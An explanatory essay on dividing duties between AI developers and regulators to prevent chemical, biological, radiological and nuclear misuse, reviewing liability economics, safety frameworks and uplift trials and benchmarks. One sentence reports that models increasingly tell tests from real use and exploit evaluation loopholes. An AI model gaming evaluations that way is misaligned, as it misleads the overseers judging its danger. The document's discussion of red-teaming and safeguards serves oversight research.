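# Who should prevent the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: developers or regulators?

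## The duties, the parties and the grounds for assigning them

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons cause harm through toxic chemicals, disease-causing organisms and their toxins, dispersed radioactive material, or a nuclear explosion. For decades governments have tried to stop these weapons spreading by controlling materials, equipment and the people who handle them. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pose a problem that the designers of those controls did not have in mind. A model can find scattered technical information, explain it to a beginner and suggest why an attempt went wrong. It might give someone planning an attack part of the help that used to require a trained colleague.

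Specialists call this extra help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. A model that repeats a chapter from a textbook gives no uplift to a reader who already has the book. Developers try to reduce uplift with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train models to refuse certain requests, limit who may use them, monitor what users do, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests or answers. The uplift that remains despite these safeguards is called residual uplift, and any division of responsibility has to reduce it.

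Concern has grown as models have become more capable. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, recount that when OpenAI examined GPT-4 in 2023, it saw a key risk in the model's ability to shorten a non-expert's research by gathering public information that was hard to find. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. These results are weaker evidence than a measurement of that help, which would take controlled trials.

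### What an attacker lacks

The obstacle to making a weapon differs across the CBRN categories. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and states hold most of both under guard, so instructions alone are not enough to build one. Radiological weapons only scatter radioactive material. This material is easier to obtain because hospitals and factories hold some of it under licence, but the weapons do far less damage. Chemical weapons use ingredients that industry trades for ordinary purposes, and governments watch the trade in the most worrying ones.

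Biological work needs little that is rare. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature and multiply by themselves, and much of the equipment is standard in any teaching or research laboratory. Lack of skill stops most people, and an AI model might supply that skill. The developer's safeguards therefore matter most for biology, and add little to the controls that states already place on nuclear material.

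States cannot leave the problem to companies, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws against CBRN proliferation by non-state actors. Pan and Cheng cite this resolution and want governments to affirm that it extends to the risks from AI. Existing specialist bodies are poorly suited to overseeing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot rewrite its guidance as fast as the models change.

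### Whom experts hold responsible

The dispute centres on two parties. The developer is the company that trains a general-purpose model and decides how to release it. The regulator is a public body with legal power to set, check or enforce duties. They work alongside government evaluators, which are state testing institutes without a regulator's legal power, and independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's risk assessment.

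*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which experts scored the responsibility of these parties, or of broader groups that contain them. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the AI risks, from a list of 24, on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

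Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors", a category that combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored in the same range on most of them. Affected members of the public scored 2 to 3 on most risks, although the panel thought they and AI users were the most exposed to harm. One expert focused on developers because they choose the design and default settings that shape all of a model's output. Another put governments first because protecting the public "ultimately falls on them".

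The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as one causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For the category that contains CBRN weapons, the average estimate was 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures, and 12 per cent if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These figures are not the odds of a CBRN attack.

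The category also includes malware, autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count. The study has no separate rating for CBRN. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialise in.

The responsibility scores have a different weakness. Each score combined three questions in a single number: who can act, who should act and whose failure would let the harm happen. Two parties that both score 5 may therefore have the same duty or quite separate ones. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared across many actors can end up held by none. To give a more specific answer than "both", one has to divide the work into separate duties.

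### Twelve duties and four questions

Preventing misuse consists of at least twelve mitigation duties, which are specific tasks that each reduce misuse. The questions for each duty are who performs it, who sets the standard, who checks that it is met, and who is liable for failure.

Testing shows why the questions need separate answers, since people would use the term "developer testing" for two different arrangements. In one, a company writes, runs and marks its own test, and loses nothing if the test misses a dangerous ability. In the other, the company runs a test that a regulator specified, an outside evaluator repeats part of it, and a court can fine the company for hiding the result.

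The table lists the parties that could plausibly fill each role. Laws differ on which of them actually do.

| Duty | Performs | Sets the standard | Checks | Pays for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model the threat: work out which attackers a model might help, and with what | Developer's specialists; security and health agencies | Developer or government | Officials with security clearance | Mostly the public, since an overlooked threat leaves little proof of fault |
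| Set the capability threshold: the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or other action | Developer or regulator | Legislature, if it defines acceptable risk; otherwise whoever writes the threshold | Regulator or independent evaluator | The public if it is too lax; developer and honest users if it is too strict |
| Test the model | Developer or evaluators | Developer, standards body or regulator | An evaluator that repeats the tests | Developer where the law penalises bad testing; otherwise the public |
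| Build safeguards | Developer | Developer or regulator | Evaluators who try to defeat them | Developer through fines or damages; the public for the rest |
| Vet users | Developer or a reseller | Developer, regulator or professional body | Auditor who samples the decisions | The public if an attacker gets in; researchers if they stay locked out |
| Monitor use | Whoever holds the logs, usually the developer | Developer, within privacy law | Auditor with access to the logs | The public; users whose privacy suffers |
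| Secure the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model | Developer and its cloud provider | Developer or a state security agency | Security auditors | Developer, which loses its property; the public, if thieves misuse it |
| Report incidents | Developer | Regulator | Regulator, against other sources | Developer, if the law fines silence |
| Decide on release | Developer, or a regulator with a veto | Developer or legislature | Regulator or court | The public if release comes too early; developer if it comes too late |
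| Verify that the developer did what it said | Evaluators or regulator | Regulator | Whoever supervises the evaluators | The evaluator's reputation or licence; the public |
| Investigate suspects | Police and intelligence agencies | Legislature | Courts and oversight bodies | The public; innocent people under suspicion |
| Punish | Courts and regulators | Legislature | Appeal courts | The public; anyone wrongly convicted |

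Some of the duties in these rows are easy to assign. A regulator could not build safeguards into a company's model or watch its traffic hour by hour without more or less running the company. No company may search a suspect's house. Vetting restricts access, but it also makes trusted access possible, where vetted users such as biosecurity researchers get a model with fewer restrictions.

The dispute is over who should set thresholds, run tests, decide on release and handle verification. Either developers or regulators could take on these duties, and so far developers have mostly done so by choice. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most such risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote,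 though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

### The case for developers and the case for regulators

Developers know what went into a model's training, hold versions that nobody outside the company has seen, and can run thousands of tests before a regulator begins its review. They also control the service through which most people reach the model, so they can refuse a request, close an account, search the logs for similar behaviour and change a classifier the same day. Pan and Cheng call the developer the party "most familiar with the model and most capable of implementing access controls". They propose taxing AI products according to each one's evaluated potential to contribute to CBRN risks, so that developers gain by adding safety features or restricting access to the most dangerous models.

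The main objection concerns motive, since every restriction reduces a developer's sales, speed or goodwill, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, because a company that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability bears the losses alone, and its rivals need not follow. Developers' knowledge of their models is also limited. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even an honest developer could miss a dangerous capability. Developers also cannot control access to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

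Regulators have no product to sell. They can draw on classified knowledge about who is seeking these weapons and where past efforts failed, much of which a government would not share with a private company. They can legally compel a company to hand over records and, if the statute allows, stop a release. They can also bind every developer to the same rule, which addresses the collective-action problem by removing much of the disadvantage of being more careful than rivals.

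One argument against relying on regulators is that they can know less than the companies they oversee. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a fixed technical rule works only if the regulator knows exactly which actions or outcomes to require, and that AI varies and changes too much for that. Regulators who are independent of a company may also still be influenced by the national interest in its success. Pan and Cheng think that national authorities are reluctant to stifle a strategic industry, and that neither the authorities nor the companies have an incentive to prioritize nuclear risks that seem remote.

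These objections do not cancel out, because they have different remedies. A law can strengthen developers' weak incentive to prevent misuse by changing the consequences of failure, while regulators can partly make up for their lack of knowledge by hiring specialists and compelling disclosure. Economists have long studied the choice between these two remedies.

### Liability or regulation

A state can let people act as they wish and make them pay for the harm they do, which is liability. Or it can tell them beforehand what precautions to take, which is safety regulation. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that decide which works better:

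- whether the private party or the public authority knows more about the risk
- whether the party that does the harm could pay for all of it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

A companion paper gives the reasoning in mathematical form. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the party to choose the x that makes

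x + p(x) × h

as small as possible, because that sum is the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that fears only the courts will minimise a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that someone sues after the harm, y is the value of the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and those assets. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes less care than it should.

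To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. A firm worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so even if a lawsuit were certain to follow and succeed, its own expected loss would be $5 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $50 million but the firm's by only $2.5 million, so on this reckoning the firm would decline it.

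Even a firm worth $1 trillion would reject the same safeguard if it had a one in four chance of being sued. Its expected liability would be $25 million, rather than the full $100 million it would face if a suit were certain, and the safeguard would save it only $12.5 million. This calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the fear of prison, all of which favor adopting the safeguard.

There are reasons to expect a low q here. The attacker is the obvious defendant and probably has little money. To win damages from the developer, victims would have to show that its model made a difference, even though the attacker also had textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. The best evidence might be in the developer's own logs. The problem is milder for smaller attacks. A large developer could easily pay for a poisoning that does $200 million in harm, so the prospect of damages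 could change what it does, provided that victims can prove the connection. Compulsory insurance, which Saeri and colleagues mention as a possible instrument, would make more money available to victims.

Regulation works even when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, since the firm must take the required care whatever it owns. But in Shavell's model, the regulator knows only how dangerous firms are on average and cannot tell them apart, so it sets one standard for all. Firms that pose less than the average risk then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous spend too little. Shavell shows that regulation does better than liability if firms' assets or their chance of being sued are low enough, or if the firms are similar enough for one standard to suit them.

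Using regulation and liability together is often better than using either alone. Firms must meet the regulator's standard and also pay for harm, so the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires, and the regulator can set it lower. But if the chance of being sued or the firm's assets are so small that no firm exceeds the standard, liability adds nothing. That may be close to the case for an attack that causes a trillion dollars of damage, but the combination looks more useful for much smaller attacks.

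An extension of the model closely resembles the CBRN case. In it, the harm has one component that only the firm knows and another, common to all firms, that only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the second component, they take too little care, and a standard can correct this. In the CBRN case, a developer knows what its model can do, while a security service may know how many people are trying to build such a weapon and what has held them back.

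Shavell's analysis fits misuse imperfectly because he modelled accidents. In misuse, a third party intends the harm and can choose the AI model with the weakest safeguards. If one developer takes more care, the attacker may just switch to a competitor's model, which strengthens the argument for a common standard.

Of the 1984 criteria, knowledge therefore supports both sides, while ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation for the largest harms. Administrative cost is less clear. Courts cost little until someone sues, whereas a regulator needs staff every year, even in the many years when nothing happens, though it would have few companies to watch at the frontier.

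### Making firms plan for their own risks

Management-based regulation can use the developer's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two other kinds of rule. Technology-based rules tell a firm which equipment or steps to use, and performance-based rules set a result that it must reach. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and often to carry out the plan.

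The third kind suits problems where officials cannot easily measure the result and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule. Both conditions hold for CBRN misuse. Nobody can measure how many attacks a safeguard has prevented, and a safeguard that suits this year's model may not suit next year's.

American food safety rules work this way. Meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Since 1996 meat and poultry processors have had to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where each can be controlled, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records for inspectors. After the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, which killed more than 2,000 people, American officials took a similar approach to plants that handle dangerous chemicals. A developer's safety framework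 is broadly similar, since it identifies hazards, sets thresholds and specifies responses, but unlike a meat processor's plan it is not mandatory.

Coglianese and Crum argue for this kind of regulation across AI, and cite evidence that it can work in other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in states that made firms plan to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after the food rules came in. They add that it does not guarantee good results. Illness and pollution are common enough to count, but CBRN attacks are too rare, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect signs that safeguards work, such as how often testers defeat the safeguards.

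Coglianese and Crum do not rule out fixed rules for dangers that are specific and well understood. Some CBRN requests pose such dangers, and a law could require models to refuse them while leaving the developer to plan for the rest.

The effectiveness of a planning duty depends on its details. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans but not to follow them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm with little reason to care may treat planning as a formality, or choose the plan that is cheapest to carry out. Vague criteria make such a plan hard to challenge, but very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

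Officials can require firms to have their plans approved before acting on them. Canada did this for fish processors, while the poorly funded American regulator checked plans afterwards. One American chemical safety rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, so approving each plan individually would be expensive. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a regulator could read every plan closely if it had staff able to judge them.

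A regulator that lacks the resources to inspect developers itself can let them hire outside auditors. Auditors bring expertise and save public money, but the developers they inspect pay their fees, and Coglianese and Lazer expect these auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. The regulator then has to find out both whether the developer broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed.

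## Trials that measure how much AI helps with dangerous biology

Developers who write safety plans and regulators who review them both need to know how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers measure this with question benchmarks, expert red-teaming, and controlled trials with people. They have done most of this work in biology, where attackers are more likely to lack skill than materials.

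A question benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on such questions in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A benchmark measures the model's knowledge rather than what a person could do with it. When models did worse than experts, companies could use a low score to help rule out danger. This is now difficult because, according to the research group Epoch AI, models beat experts on most public question sets about biological risk.

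In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers, question the model at length and judge how useful its answers are. They can establish that a model can give a dangerous answer, but they cannot easily tell whether a beginner would have known to ask for it or would have found the same information with a search engine.

In a controlled trial, researchers split volunteers at random into two groups, give both groups access to the web and one of them an AI model as well, and set everyone the same task. If a share p₁ succeeds with the model and a share p₀ without it, the uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀. The model can also make no difference or even lower the success rate, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word presupposes an improvement.

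### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial in a laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 could use the web and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use only the web.

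Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no protocols, and had to pick suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

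Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with access to AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

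The separate tasks lean the other way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates:

| Task | Web and models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

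None of these differences reached statistical significance in the full group. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and model users also finished it about six days earlier. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, though people who keep attending are no longer a purely random sample. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of model users completed the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

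The trial was too small for the effect it was meant to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and outside forecasters expected 12 and 27. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes it unlikely that these models give beginners a very large benefit, but a modest one remains quite possible.

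It is harder to say what a larger benefit would mean for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is a reminder that success in the laboratory is only one part of an attack.

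The design limits what policymakers can conclude from the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not measure residual uplift. The researchers also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and let participants attempt the tasks separately. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies and then combine the steps.

The models in the trial are also outdated. Participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. By late 2026 developers had released several stronger generations. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on the design but gave them no authority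 over it.

### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If that is what beginners lack, better written advice will not help them much. The participants' responses give this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, model users became less confident in the models, while people without access became more confident that the models would have helped.

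Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which a model should be good at. Of the 60 model users who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that poor bench technique was the main obstacle.

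Many of the 56, however, had ordered right and wrong pieces together. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did. People who choose well may also be better at lab work, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces. Still, the models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, and as of November 2026 they still described such trials as yet to come.

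Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued, in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can describe those things in words. They then held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

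Brent and McKelvey's evidence is a form of red-teaming, since they judged the models' text themselves and no beginner tried to follow it. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had newer models and mostly failed. But the trial also supports part of Brent and McKelvey's case. More than half of the people without a model kept their cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill.

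In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists offer a way to reconcile the two. They distinguish routine laboratory technique, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to learn. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only routine technique.

If they are right, a barrier that someone can overcome with online videos offers the public little protection, but it also leaves a model little to add, so the model's help does not count as uplift. A model would make more difference by supplying judgement, which the 2025 models failed to do well. Neither a developer nor a regulator can safely assume that the next release will have the same gap.

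### Tests on computers and on paper

The measured effects are much larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biological experience eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the web alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with models did better than the experts on three of them.

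The sample was small. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had technical training, and most of them did a single task. A few participants found some of the questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and more time might have narrowed the gap.

Unlike the laboratory trial, this study gives a hint about residual uplift. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure relies on participants' recall rather than a test of the safeguards, and it concerns models from 2025.

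The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did when using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on the two trials, that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience.

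Other researchers have asked people to write attack plans and had experts grade them. RAND and OpenAI each published such a study in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using AI. The models they tested are now old, so the studies are mainly of historical interest.

Developers took up the method slowly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed only one, Anthropic, that had reported a trial with people. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. A developer's own trial can therefore affect how it protects a model, though Anthropic chose the test and decided what response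 the result required.

Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model, in April 2026. The tests included expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to an online summary of the card headed *Section 2*, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with the new model, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The drop in errors from one model to the next is still worrying.

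### Chemical, radiological and nuclear uplift

All the laboratory evidence concerns biology. The most substantial study of AI's help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans across these three categories and biology, using either a search engine or a model that had not yet been released.

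One group planned with the model from the start and another planned without it. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This design let the researchers separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear in both comparisons.

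Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift, despite the concern that biology attracts elsewhere. Across all four categories, experts rated some of the model's guidance as equal to an expert's in between 19 and 69 per cent of the plans they assessed. Expert-quality guidance was therefore much more common than a measurable gain over the web, so anyone who judged the model on its answers alone would have overestimated the uplift.

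The radiological finding deserves follow-up, though an attacker with a good plan would still have to get the material. Participants in the nuclear exercise planned how to obtain and move nuclear material, not how to build a weapon, so the result doesn't show whether AI helps with bomb design. Every estimate of success is an expert's opinion, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data and updating its content filters. It retested the model before wider release and found that it no longer crossed the threshold. A developer can make such changes quickly because it has access to its own model. But Amazon and its partner also defined material uplift, ran the test and judged whether the changes had worked. An outside evaluator could have repeated at least the last step.

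One study of one model is weak evidence for conclusions about three categories of weapon. Active Site suggests extending its laboratory method to chemical synthesis, where a trial with harmless substances seems feasible. Safe practical trials for nuclear work are harder to imagine.

### Benchmark scores and the reports that contain them

Trials are rare, so most claims about a new model still rest on benchmarks. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks into a single score, covering abilities such as solving laboratory problems and writing code to run laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows the index rising clearly across successive generations of models. The title refers to Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability surprised governments, and SecureBio wants governments to prepare for a similar surprise in biology.

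A reader commenting under the article asks how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than showing that the model is better at structured tests. SecureBio acknowledges that causing harm with biology requires physical work. Hong and colleagues' trial strengthens the objection, because their participants had access to models that already beat experts on benchmarks.

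Some newer models score lower on the index than older ones in the same family because developers have trained them to refuse risky questions. A lower score could mean less ability or better safeguards, and a regulator would need to know which. The index is more useful for signalling that a trial is needed than for measuring danger.

Some developers are trying to make benchmarks more like practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on tidy published charts may not reflect the ambiguity of a real laboratory. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes a simulated laboratory workflow, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Both test the model without a human beginner using it.

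Outsiders can judge such results only if the developer explains how it got them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It asks a developer to state, among other things, which threat a test addresses, how experts scored on it, which safeguards were active and what result would have changed the conclusion. Developers may leave sensitive details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government evaluator, and publish a statement from it. STREAM does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming. It assesses how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test can pass if the description is clear.

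Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have proved the conclusion wrong.

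Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it had used an easier format with a single right answer to each question. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that the easier format did not show.

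These reports came out before STREAM existed, and developers may have improved since. Reed and colleagues do not accuse anyone of concealment. But an official who read only the published reports could have missed both results, and a legal duty to test would not have helped without a duty to report the method. A regulator could impose a reporting duty fairly easily, since it leaves the design of the test to the developer.

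### Who could run trials more often

Luca Righetti, a co-author of both the laboratory trial and STREAM, drew lessons from the trial in his post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

Developers' release schedules allow time only for faster tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of an OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio found the model highly capable but saw no distinct jump in biological ability. Three weeks is enough time for benchmarks and some tests of safeguards, but not for an eight-week laboratory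 trial.

Righetti therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, on several models together, and using benchmarks for the releases in between. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Joint funding makes sense because every developer benefits from knowing how far to trust a benchmark. If contributions were voluntary, some developers could benefit without paying, but a regulator could prevent that by making contributions compulsory.

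The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial shows that they are too weak. This does not hold for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Righetti also warns that safeguards take months to build, so developers should have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

### What the trials leave uncompared

All of these trials compare people who have a model with people who do not, or people with one model and people with another. Deciding who should hold which duty would require comparing arrangements, such as one in which developers set and mark their own tests and one in which a regulator does. None of the studies described here estimates how much more AI would still help with dangerous biology under one arrangement than under the other.

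A trial with three groups would be a start: one using only the web, one using a model without safeguards, and one using the same model as released to the public. The difference between the last two groups would show how much uplift the developer's safeguards remove. Researchers could repeat the trial after a new law took effect, but the models would also have changed, making it hard to isolate the law's effect. For now, anyone deciding who should be responsible has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well developers and public bodies carry out their existing duties.

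## Company safety frameworks: developers set and meet their own duties

Developers took on most of the duties related to testing before any law required it, and they wrote their own rules for these duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, has two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, which cover each step from choosing the threats to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

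### From threat model to threshold

Anthropic plans for two threats. In one, an individual or small group with modest resources makes a known chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a better-funded team, perhaps with expert help, creates a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic prioritizes diseases that could cause a pandemic. It expects that attackers using chemical weapons would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to notice.

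Anthropic leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its analysis because it thinks attackers lack materials more than knowledge. It works separately with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. These priorities are reasonable, but a company that chooses its own scope can leave out a category that other people's tests would flag. Amazon's trial, for example, flagged radiological plans.

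For known weapons, Anthropic uses the test results to decide whether a model gets baseline protections (AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2) or the stronger ASL-3. In its planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on a marking scheme for acquiring a biological weapon. People who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, though all of them made critical errors. The increase of 2.53 times was below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for it.

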